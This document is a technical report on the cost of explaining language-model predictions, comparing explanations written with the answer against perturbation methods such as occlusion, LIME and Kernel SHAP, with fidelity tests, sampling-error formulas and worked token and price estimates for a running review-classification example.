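# The cost of explaining AI predictions: explanations produced with the answer versus attribution by repeated testing

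## Two ways to explain a prediction, and how cost and fidelity are measured

A machine-learning model can label a film review as negative without giving a reason. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply the reason, and for language models there are two main methods. The model can write an explanation in the same answer as the label. This is attractive because it takes little extra computation, but the explanation is not guaranteed to match what drove the label. Alternatively, a separate procedure can change the review many times, run the model on each changed copy and record which changes affected the answer. The computation required grows with every run.

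Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tried both kinds of explanation on ChatGPT. One review they used was a single-sentence complaint that it is "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the whole film in a coma. They asked ChatGPT to score every word from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and then to give a label and a confidence. It gave "coma" −0.7, "never" −0.5 and "good" 0.8, and labelled the review negative with a confidence of 0.7. The scores give readers an explanation for the label. But "good" has the largest score in the sentence even though it is part of a complaint, and readers can't tell from the scores whether the word actually pushed the model towards a positive label.

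Deleting words does offer a way. Take out "coma", run the model on what is left and compare the two confidences. If confidence in "negative" falls from 0.70 to 0.45 (the second figure is invented), "coma" contributed 0.25. Doing the same for every word yields a full set of scores. This procedure is occlusion, and its formula is

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

where f is the model's confidence in its original label, x is the text and w is the word under test. The re-runs must keep the original instructions, as Huang and colleagues point out, because a model with a different prompt is in effect a different model.

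### Terms

Here, a prediction is the label a model outputs for an input. The network produces it with a forward pass, one run of its computation. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of one. They need one forward pass to read the prompt and one more for each token they write. A model call is one request to a model with one input, however many forward passes it takes.

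A feature attribution scores each part of the input (a word, a sentence, an image patch) by how much it contributed to the prediction. ChatGPT's list and the occlusion scores are both feature attributions, so the form of an explanation does not show how it was produced. A perturbation is a changed copy of the input, usually with parts removed or masked, used to test how the model's output changes.

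In this report, a self-explanation is one that the model itself produces, in the same call as the prediction unless stated otherwise. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the prediction. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) instead uses "post-hoc" for a rationale that the model writes after its answer, which this report calls a self-explanation.

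A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the label in the same call cannot have influenced it. ChatGPT wrote its word scores first, so the label could depend on them. But the model also had the whole review in its prompt and could have based the label on that directly.

Some post-hoc methods use gradients instead of perturbations. The gradient for a word is the rate at which the output would change if the word's numerical representation moved slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all words, so the method takes little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals. Huang and colleagues could not compute gradients for ChatGPT because OpenAI does not expose them. Gradients can also mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from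 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a method that uses only that slope would rate the feature as nearly irrelevant. Averaging the slope along the whole path from 0 to 1 fixes this but requires many more passes. Perturbation methods don't need access to a model's internals, so they are the usual choice for models available only through a provider's interface.

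### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, which many papers call "faithfulness", is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), warn against confusing the two. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because it learned to imitate human ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the other model made its decisions. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

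Measurements also show that an explanation method can agree better with human judgments than another method and still score lower on fidelity. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts in which people marked the evidence for each label, scored the words of film reviews in several ways for the same classifier. Attention weights, which the network uses internally to combine words, agreed better with the human markings than LIME, a perturbation method (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME scored higher on a test of fidelity (0.187 against 0.129). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) likewise argues that an explanation resembling a human one need not score high on fidelity tests.

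Fidelity is also separate from correctness. If a model mislabels a review because it misread a joke, a faithful explanation points to the joke. Teofili and colleagues note that such an explanation helps people find out why the model erred.

### Tests of fidelity

The most common tests remove text and measure how the output changes. Suppose an explanation of the coma review cites two words, "never" and "coma", and the model's confidence in "negative" is 0.70. The confidences in this example are invented.

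To measure comprehensiveness, a tester removes the cited words and runs the model again. If confidence drops from 0.70 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.40. A high value means that the cited words mattered. A negative value means that the model's confidence rose without them, which is unexpected if they were the reason for its label. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only the cited words. If "never coma" alone gives a confidence of 0.60, sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. A low value is good because it means that the cited words alone preserve most of the confidence. (*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reverses the sign, so that high is good.) The two measures detect different faults. For example, if "never" is enough by itself to keep the label negative, an explanation that cites "coma" but omits "never" may pass on sufficiency and fail on comprehensiveness.

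An explanation that cites the entire review would score well on both tests, so the tests are fair only between explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the average number of words that human annotators marked for that kind of text. They also score random words as a baseline for interpreting the other scores. On the film reviews, random words scored 0.058 on the fidelity test and LIME scored 0.187.

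A removal curve avoids the need for an arbitrary cut-off. The tester removes the top-scored parts in steps and records how the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the drops in confidence, so a larger number is better. Teofili and colleagues, who study whether two database records describe the same thing, remove from 10 to 90 per cent of the features across a whole dataset. They plot the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed matches and false ones, and report the area under the curve, where smaller is better. For example, if the model uses the model numbers to tell a Nikon D850 listing from a Nikon D750 listing, a faithful ranking puts those numbers first, and accuracy drops sharply at the first step. A ranking that starts with "full-frame" keeps accuracy high for longer, which makes the area larger.

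In any removal test, a drop in confidence may come mostly from damage to the sentence rather than from the word itself. Without "coma", for example, the review breaks off mid-phrase. Retraining the model on texts with the words already removed can help, but Sarpong and Commey note that each point on the curve then requires a full retraining. The tests can also contradict one another. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that explanations that need the fewest removals to flip a label may have the worst sufficiency.

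Huang and colleagues observe that occlusion has a built-in advantage on a test of whether removing the top word flips the label, because occlusion ranks words by the effect of removing them. Comparing self-explanations with perturbation using only removal tests therefore favours perturbation.

Counterfactual explanations need a different test. A counterfactual explanation is an edited input that is supposed to change the prediction, and it is valid if the prediction does change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model rates at high risk of heart disease. When prompted for a change that would alter this prediction, the model generates the explanation that a pressure of 110 would have led it to predict low risk. To test this, someone submits the edited record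 in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. If the model still outputs "high risk", the explanation was false. This is about as direct as a fidelity test can be, because the explanation is a claim about the model's output that one more call can check.

But validity alone is easy to achieve. An edit that turns every complaint in a review into praise will almost certainly flip the label, but it shows next to nothing about which complaint mattered. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues therefore also measure minimality, which is the distance from the original input to the edited one minus the distance from the original to the nearest input that would have flipped the label.

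Free-text explanations often cite no exact words and propose no edit. Researchers judge these by simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's output on new inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients who differ only in age and get different diagnoses from the same model. An explanation of the first diagnosis that mentions the role of age should help a reader predict the second. The reader, usually another language model, guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent (again invented figures), the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, which is a normalised gain of 0.3. A negative gain means the explanation misled the reader.

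Simulatability can measure both kinds of explanation on one scale. Hong and Roth turned perturbation scores into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and tested them alongside rationales that the models wrote themselves, on 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages. Their results also show that a gain in simulatability reflects more than fidelity. Step-by-step reasoning from one model, Llama-3-8B, raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting that model's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting other models' answers. Much of the gain must therefore have come from information about the passage, which any model's answer would reflect.

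The result also depends on the reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of different strengths as readers. Explanations from specially trained models helped the weak readers and hurt the strong ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also includes human readers.

Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so there is no true explanation to compare with and every test is a proxy. Better test design will not remove this problem. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) go further in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* and argue that the existing tests for free-text explanations measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. That description seems right, but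 the limitation matters less to someone who wants to know how the model will treat the next review than to someone who wants to know what happened inside it.

### Four measures of cost

The cost of an explanation can be measured in model calls, tokens, time or money. Calls are the basic unit for methods that test a model from outside, since each perturbed copy of the input usually needs its own call. Counting tokens also accounts for the size of each call, including both the input tokens the model reads and the output tokens it writes. Time is how long the user waits. Money is the provider's bill, or the hardware cost for anyone who runs the model themselves.

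Teofili and colleagues count the tokens used for an explanation, while Huang and colleagues report model calls and minutes. In the latter study, a LIME explanation took 183 perturbed copies of the input on average and about 20 minutes.

Calls, time, tokens and money can rank the same methods differently. Suppose one method makes a single call and writes a 300-token explanation, while another makes 20 calls and gets a one-token label from each. The first makes fewer calls but may well take longer, because it has to write its 300 tokens one after another, while the 20 calls do not depend on each other and can run in parallel if the provider allows it. Sarpong and Commey describe RISE, a method that masks parts of the input at random, as "embarrassingly parallel". A search that chooses each deletion based on the last result cannot run its calls this way. When the input is long, the 20 calls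 use more tokens, because the model reads nearly all of the input each time. The difference in price is proportionally smaller, because providers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

### A running example

In the example used here to compare methods, a language model receives a 500-token prompt containing 100 tokens of instructions and a review of 20 sentences with 20 tokens each. It answers with a one-token label, "negative". The prediction alone takes one call, with 500 input tokens and one output token. The 400-token review is shorter than the film reviews that DeYoung and colleagues used, which average 774 tokens.

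The instructions stay the same in every perturbed copy, so a copy with one sentence missing has 480 tokens. An attribution can score the review's 20 sentences or its 400 tokens. This choice determines how many calls a method makes if it removes one part at a time.

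## What attribution by perturbation costs

Occlusion needs one changed copy of the input for each part it scores. Methods that remove parts in combination usually need hundreds or thousands of copies.

### Occlusion

Occlusion comes from image recognition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering one part of a photograph after another with a grey square while monitoring the classifier's output. Applied to text, the method needs one call per part on top of the original prediction, so the 20-sentence review needs 20 extra calls. Each copy of the review, with one sentence removed, has 480 tokens, so the extra calls use 9,600 input tokens, about 19 times as many as the prediction used.

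Removing one part at a time can understate the influence of parts that provide overlapping evidence. In an invented example, a review has only two sentences, "The acting is poor" and "The plot is dull", and the model's confidence in the label "negative" is 0.90 for the full review, 0.85 for the first sentence alone, 0.80 for the second alone and 0.50 for an empty review. Deleting the first sentence lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80, so it scores 0.10. The second scores 0.05. Together the two sentences raised the confidence by 0.40, but their scores add up to only 0.15, because either sentence alone keeps the confidence high. In a review with ten complaints, every complaint could score close to zero.

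Occlusion can also assign too much credit. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each input a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output being explained.

Both errors come from interactions, where the effect of one part depends on which other parts are present. If every sentence added a fixed amount to the confidence, 20 calls would be enough, and the methods that use more calls would give the same scores. To find interactions, the tester has to remove several parts at once, and there are many possible combinations.

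### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes random combinations and then fits a simple model to the results. For the 20-sentence review it works like this:

1. Choose at random how many sentences to keep and which ones. Write the choice as a list z of 20 ones and zeros, where 1 means that the sentence stays.
2. Run the model on the shortened review and record its confidence, f(z).
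3. Give the copy a weight π(z) that is larger the more closely the copy resembles the full review. The formula is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Repeat many times, then find the linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ that makes the weighted error, the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², as small as possible.

The coefficients w₁ to w₂₀ are the attributions. Users can cap the number of parts that receive a coefficient to keep the explanation short enough to read.

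The number of copies is adjustable, and the LIME software package's documentation lists defaults of 5,000 for text and 1,000 for images. When the method was new, 5,000 runs of a typical text classifier took little time. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but an image network took them about 10 minutes per explanation. With a language model, 5,000 copies of the running example come to about 1.5 million input tokens, since an average copy keeps roughly half of the review.

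People who apply LIME to language models therefore often use fewer copies. Huang and colleagues used 183 on average. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses 2^N copies for a prompt of N sentences, up to a maximum of 1,000. Its prompts have about 15 sentences, which allow 32,768 combinations, so in practice each explanation takes the full 1,000 calls.

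A linear model can't represent interactions, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is highly non-linear even near the input being explained. The user can see when this happens because the package reports an R² score for how well the linear model fits the sampled outputs. Computing the score requires no extra calls to the original model.

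### Shapley values

Choosing LIME's weights takes judgement, and a different σ can change the scores. Shapley values replace that judgement with a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the rule divides the model's confidence among the parts of the input.

Imagine starting with an empty review and adding the sentences back one at a time. The Shapley value of sentence i is the change in confidence when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the two-sentence review, "The acting is poor" raises the confidence by 0.35 if it is added first (from 0.50 to 0.85) and by 0.10 if it is added second (from 0.80 to 0.90), so its Shapley value is 0.225. "The plot is dull" gets the average of 0.30 and 0.05, which is 0.175. The two values add up to 0.40, the whole rise in confidence.

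The formula groups the orders by which sentences come before i:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every subset of the sentences other than i, |S| is the number of sentences in S, and v(S) is the model's confidence when given only those sentences. The fraction is the probability that exactly the sentences in S come before i in a random order.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) give the main argument for preferring Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They consider all explanations that give each part a score and add up the scores, a class that includes LIME, and show that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, an absent part must score zero, and if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination of parts, its score must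 not go down. LIME's usual weights break the first or third condition.

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the review's sentences. Twenty sentences have 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets, counting the full review and the empty one. At an average of 300 tokens per copy, explaining one label takes about 315 million input tokens. This assumes that the tester stores each output and reuses it for all 20 sentences. *llmSHAP*, a 2025 paper on Shapley values for language models, puts the number of calls without storage on the order of 2^n × n for n features, or about 21 million here. Each additional sentence doubles the number of subsets, and Sarpong and Commey describe exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 features.

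### Estimating Shapley values

Permutation sampling avoids the full count by averaging over a few random orders instead of all of them. Each order of n sentences needs n + 1 copies of the review, from empty to full, so four orders of 20 sentences take 84 calls.

Lundberg and Lee found another way, Kernel SHAP. It follows LIME's procedure but changes the weights. A copy that keeps |S| of the n parts gets the weight

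π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. If the regression uses all subsets, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With a random sample of subsets they are estimates. For 20 sentences, a copy with a single sentence has a weight of 0.05, and so does a copy with a single sentence missing. A copy with ten sentences has a weight of about one millionth. LIME's weights, by contrast, are high only for copies close to the full review. Kernel SHAP's formula gives infinite weight to the full review and the empty one, which in practice forces the scores to add up to the difference between those two outputs.

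Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP needs fewer model evaluations than direct sampling for similar accuracy, because each perturbed copy of the input helps to estimate all the scores at once. The SHAP package's documentation gives a default of 2n + 2,048 evaluations per prediction, where n is the number of features scored. For 20 sentences, that is 2,088 calls and about 626,000 input tokens.

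The table shows how many calls and roughly how many input tokens the running example takes, first with the review split into sentences and then into its 400 tokens.

| Method | Calls, 20 sentences | Input tokens | Calls, 400 tokens | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 20 | 9,600 | 400 | 200,000 |
| Permutation sampling, 4 orders | 84 | 25,000 | 1,604 | 481,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, package default | 2,088 | 626,000 | 2,848 | 854,000 |
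| LIME, package default | 5,000 | 1.5 million | 5,000 | 1.5 million |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 315 million | about 2.6 × 10^120 | – |

Moving from sentences to tokens multiplies the number of model calls for occlusion by about 20 and makes exact Shapley values infeasible on any computer. The LIME default does not change, and the Kernel SHAP default rises by only 760 calls, so with both methods each token's score rests on less evidence than each sentence's did. Kernel SHAP has 104 copies for each sentence but only 7 for each token. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) mentions a common rule of thumb of about 10 perturbations per feature, which would mean 200 copies for the sentences and 4,000 for the tokens, and notes that the rule quickly exceeds realistic budgets. The SHAP package also keeps only ten features by default, so at least 390 of the 400 tokens would receive a score of zero whatever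 their real effect.

The number of input tokens grows faster than the length of the text, because a longer text has more parts to remove and each copy is longer. If the review had 40 sentences instead of 20, sentence-level occlusion would take 40 calls of 880 tokens each, or 35,200 input tokens, which is 3.7 times the number for 20 sentences.

The length of the output also matters. The running example has a one-token label, but many language-model answers are longer. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, estimates that explaining a single output token with Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred calls. For an eight-token question with a six-token answer, it describes explaining the answer one token at a time, which produces 48 scores.

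### Sampling error

LIME and Kernel SHAP look at a random sample of subsets, so a second run on the same review gives somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME explanations. The uncertainty matters most when scores are close together. If two sentences score 0.10 and 0.07 and each score has a standard error of 0.04, nobody can tell from that run which sentence mattered more. (These figures, too, are invented.)

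In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) proved that the variance of the scores falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of copies, for a version of the method that they could analyse exactly. They could not prove this for ordinary Kernel SHAP, but observed the same rate in experiments. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls in proportion to 1/√m, and halving it takes four times as many calls.

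Starting from the default of 2,088 calls, reducing a standard error of 0.04 to 0.02 would take 8,352 calls, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 33,408. Reducing it to about one twenty-second of its original size would take as many calls as there are subsets (1,048,576), so the tester could instead run every subset once and have no sampling error. With 400 tokens, there are too many subsets to run them all.

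Covert and Lee also give a formula for how many copies an explanation needs:

m ≈ (1 / t²) × (s / gap)²

Here gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, t is the error the user will accept as a share of that gap, and s measures how widely the least certain score varies from copy to copy. If s is half the gap, an error of 1 per cent takes 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500 copies, and an error of 0.5 per cent takes 10,000. The formula is useful because s varies between inputs, so a fixed default such as 2,088 copies will be too many for some reviews and too few for others. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) likewise finds that the stability of an estimate depends on how much the outputs fluctuate as well as on the number of subsets.

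Kernel SHAP needs fewer samples if each random subset is run together with its opposite (the parts of the input that the subset left out). In Covert and Lee's tests, this pairing achieved the same accuracy with about a ninth as many samples on average, and the reduction ranged from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 14 across four datasets. All four were tabular and used fairly simple models, such as ensembles of decision trees, so the factor could be quite different for a language model applied to a review.

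Unless the provider of a language model returns the probability of each label, a tester sees only the label. Mindful Modeler points out that some closed models return no probabilities, which makes explanations much rougher because the tester can detect only a change in the most likely token. If deleting a sentence lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 0.95 to 0.60, the label stays the same and the sentence scores zero. The tester can ask the model to write down a confidence, as Huang and colleagues did, or can make several calls for each copy and count the labels, which multiplies the cost again.

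### Two real bills

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, computed Shapley values for four open language models that read financial records and estimated the probability of an outcome such as loan repayment. They could not simply delete a field from a record, so they replaced it with values from five typical "background" records and averaged the five outputs. This multiplies every count by five. They used permutation sampling with four random orders, and for a loan record with 21 fields they calculated the cost as

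4 orders × (21 + 1) copies × 5 background records = 440 calls.

The study explained 250 records from each dataset, so the loan data alone required 110,000 calls per model, or 440 per explanation. The true figure may be closer to double, because the rule used to choose four orders assumes about 42 evaluations per order, not 22. With 42, one explanation takes 840 calls.

AlMarri and colleagues chose permutation sampling because they estimated that Kernel SHAP would need 2,205 calls per record, five times as many as their own method. Their estimate assumes that the number of calls grows with the square of the number of fields. The SHAP package's default of 2,090 subsets, with five background records each, would need 10,450 calls. The number of calls Kernel SHAP makes for the same record can therefore differ by a factor of almost five, so a comparison of call counts needs to state the number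 of subsets and the size of the background.

Attribution by perturbation takes more computation than producing an explanation with the answer. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) measured how single adjectives in a prompt, such as "academic" or "sarcastic", affect whether a model answers exam questions correctly. He treated 100 adjectives as the parts of the input and gave five models 285 multiple-choice questions, five from each of 57 subjects. For each question, he drew 200 random subsets of the adjectives, put each subset in the prompt, recorded whether the answer was right, and fitted Kernel SHAP to the results. The main experiment took 285 × 200 = 57,000 calls per model, or 285,000 for all five. Follow-up experiments on prompt wording and interactions between adjectives brought the total to about 1,425,000 calls.

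Two hundred subsets is a small sample for 100 adjectives. The SHAP package would use 2,248 by default, which would have required about 641,000 calls per model in the main experiment. By the square-root rule, the error on each question was more than three times what the default would have given. Averaging over 285 questions reduces this error, and Malmqvist considers the sample good enough for adjectives with large effects. He reports that each model's top ten adjectives passed a significance test, although the test appears to use the same answers used to select them. He acknowledges that estimates for adjectives in the middle of the range are noisier.

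The noise may explain one of the study's more surprising results. When Malmqvist repeated the experiment on a second set of exam questions, the ranking of the adjectives had almost no correlation with the first ranking for the same model (0.002 for phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama-3-70B, where 1 would be a perfect match). He concludes that the influential adjectives depend on the task, which may well be true, but a ranking that consists largely of sampling error would also fail to repeat. For phi-3, the top ten of the hundred adjectives accounted for only 13 per cent of the total effect, hardly more than the 10 per cent expected if all had equal effects. Noise can't explain everything, since the rankings for two related OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-4o-mini, did correlate at 0.44. Separating the two explanations would require a second run on the original questions, with another 57,000 calls per model.

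### Why a high bill does not guarantee fidelity

More calls reduce sampling error but don't fix several other problems. These problems limit the use of perturbation scores as the standard for judging explanations that require fewer calls.

The most basic problem is that deletions damage the text, which also distorts removal tests of fidelity. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) warns that the remaining input may no longer make sense to the model. Deleting one sentence out of 20 usually leaves a readable review, but a typical Kernel SHAP or LIME copy is missing many sentences, which leaves pronouns without the names they refer to and replies without their questions. When individual tokens are removed instead, the copies are nearly incoherent. The model still outputs a confidence for each copy, but that confidence may reflect how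 the model handles broken text more than how it handled the real review. Methods that remove more parts at once to capture interactions have this problem more often than occlusion does.

Tabular data poses a similar problem. Lundberg and Lee define Shapley values in terms of the model's expected output when only some features are known. To make this practical, they assume that the features are independent, and Kernel SHAP fills the gaps with values from other records. Real features are seldom independent, so a loan record may combine a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats an applicant who could not exist.

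Replacing words instead of deleting them does not solve the problem, since most language models have no neutral replacement. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each removed word with a special mask token and describes this as a clean baseline that avoids unnatural inputs. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learned to fill in masked tokens during training, so for it a mask does mean that a position holds no information. That paper argues that blank or padding inputs are foreign to ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next token and have no such trained state. Its argument seems stronger for the models most people use, because a mask token is neutral only if the model was trained to treat it that way.

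The choice of replacement also changes what the scores mean. In Sarpong and Commey's example with f = x₁ × x₂ and both inputs equal to 1, comparing against a starting point of (0, 0) splits the credit equally, while comparing against (1, 0) gives it all to the second input. Both results are correct because they measure changes from different starting points. The same happens with text. Mindful Modeler describes swapping a place name for other place names so that the sentence stays plausible. The score then shows how much that particular place mattered compared with other places, so a name that mattered only because some place was mentioned would score near zero. Even within the LIME package, users can choose between deleting every occurrence of a word and replacing single occurrences with a placeholder.

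Malmqvist's follow-up experiments show that an adjective's attribution can depend heavily on the position and wording of the instruction that contains it. For each model's five most influential adjectives, he either moved the instruction or rephrased it to ask the model to adopt a persona, such as an "extremely academic expert". The persona wording reversed the sign of the effect in 9 of the 25 cases. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it changed the score of "sarcastic" for Llama-3-70B from −0.072 to −0.255.

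Finally, the methods give conflicting results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on models that predict credit risk. The two methods share eight of their top ten features, but the correlation between their rankings of those eight (0.43) is not statistically significant. Home ownership ranks first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

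LIME and Kernel SHAP weight subsets differently, so their scores would differ even if every subset were included, and larger samples would not make them agree. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports a similar disagreement between methods after fine-tuning models so that their explanations better match attribution scores. Models trained on LIME scores improved when measured against LIME, but largely failed to improve when measured against Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path. Models trained on Integrated Gradients scores showed the reverse pattern. The paper concludes that each method captures a distinct notion of importance.

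Perturbation still provides evidence about the model's behaviour. If the model's confidence falls by 0.30 when sentence 7 is removed, that drop is a measurement, and a self-explanation comes with no comparable evidence. But the drop reflects only one way of removing one sentence, and a full set of Shapley values combines a million such measurements, many of them on texts that nobody would write. When a self-explanation disagrees with a set of Kernel SHAP scores, either may therefore be wrong. Running a second perturbation method, or the same method with a different kind of removal, shows how much the scores vary. If the self-explanation differs from the original scores by no more than that, the difference doesn't show that it is unfaithful.

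## What an explanation written with the answer costs

A self-explanation takes a single call, but a language model runs a forward pass for every token it writes. Adding a 60-token explanation to the label "negative" therefore adds about 60 passes, not the single pass people sometimes describe. (Some specially trained networks do output attribution scores in one pass.) The number of passes is a poor guide to the amount of computation, because a pass that reads 480 tokens does about 480 times as much arithmetic as a pass that writes one. Occlusion on the 20-sentence review makes 20 calls of one pass each, since the pass that reads the shortened review also produces the one-token label. That is a third of the passes the explanation needs, but it takes far more computation.

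### Reading and writing

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, a collection of shortcuts for running occlusion on large language models, use a common estimate of the arithmetic in a forward pass:

operations ≈ 2 × P × T

P is the number of parameters in the model and T is the number of tokens it processes. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 trillion operations to read the 500-token prompt and 8.4 trillion to write a 60-token explanation. The 20 copies that occlusion uses take 1,344 trillion operations, and 1,000 LIME copies with half the sentences removed take 42,000 trillion. Occlusion therefore takes 160 times as many operations as writing the explanation, and LIME takes 5,000 times as many.

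The gap in price is smaller, because providers charge more for each token the model writes than for each one it reads. The hardware can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but the model has to write its output one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For each writing step, the hardware has to fetch the whole model from memory (140 gigabytes, if each of the 70 billion parameters takes two bytes) to do a single token's worth of arithmetic, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Providers recover some of that time by serving many users' requests together, but writing is still slower per token than reading.

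The choice of method also affects how long the user waits. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, Vercel, which routes requests to AI providers, lists a latency of 3.4 seconds and a speed of 47 tokens per second for the OpenAI model. At that speed, a 60-token explanation takes 1.3 seconds to write and a 2,000-token one takes 43 seconds. Each occlusion call generates only one token, so 20 calls finish in about 3.4 seconds if the provider accepts them all at once, or 68 seconds if they run one after another. A thousand LIME calls take about 57 minutes one at a time, or a little over a minute if 50 run at a time.

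By combining several shortcuts, Liu and colleagues could compute approximate attributions for a large model's answer 30 times faster than the model could generate it. Plain occlusion is much slower, and on a long document it can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the answer.

### The price formulas

Two formulas cover most cases. A self-explanation adds

q × p_in + L × p_out

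to the price of the prediction, where q is the number of instruction tokens that ask for the explanation, L is the length of the explanation, and p_in and p_out are the prices of an input token and an output token. Attribution by perturbation adds

N × (T × p_in + ℓ × p_out)

where N is the number of calls, T is the average length of a perturbed prompt and ℓ is the length of the label.

If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the prediction in the running example costs as much as 500 + 5 = 505 input tokens. A 60-token explanation adds 60 × 5 = 300, not counting perhaps 20 for the instructions. Occlusion adds 20 × (480 + 5) = 9,700, and LIME with 1,000 copies adds 1,000 × (300 + 5) = 305,000. Occlusion therefore adds about 32 times as much as the explanation, and LIME about 1,000 times as much.

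An explanation written with the answer costs less than occlusion only if it is shorter than 1,940 tokens. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of step-by-step reasoning, the explanation costs 10,000 units, slightly more than occlusion. It would have to run to 61,000 tokens to cost as much as LIME.

The format of the explanation also affects its cost. ChatGPT's explanation of the coma review listed a score for every word. Each entry in such a list takes perhaps eight tokens, including brackets, quotation marks and digits, so scoring all 400 tokens of the longer review would take around 3,200 output tokens, or 16,000 units. That is more than occlusion costs for the 20 sentences, but the fairer comparison is with occlusion on the 400 separate tokens, which costs about 200,000 units. A user who needs only sentence scores can ask the model for those instead, which takes only about 100 tokens for all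 20.

The ratio of output price to input price also varies between models. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same price for input and output on Llama 3.1 70B, so occlusion costs 160 times as much as a 60-token explanation. Google charges over eight times as much for output as for input on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so occlusion costs only about 20 times as much as the explanation.

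### Prices in late 2026

For leading models, output tokens now usually cost five times as much as input tokens. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for that model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has cost $4 and $20 since 1 December 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Every figure below would therefore be half as large with that model.

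| At $8 and $40 per million tokens | Units | One review | 100,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 505 | $0.004 | $404 |
| Self-explanation, 60 tokens | 300 | $0.0024 | $240 |
| Self-explanation, 2,000 tokens | 10,000 | $0.08 | $8,000 |
| Occlusion, 20 calls | 9,700 | $0.078 | $7,760 |
| Permutation sampling, 84 calls | 25,600 | $0.20 | $20,500 |
| LIME, 1,000 calls | 305,000 | $2.44 | $244,000 |
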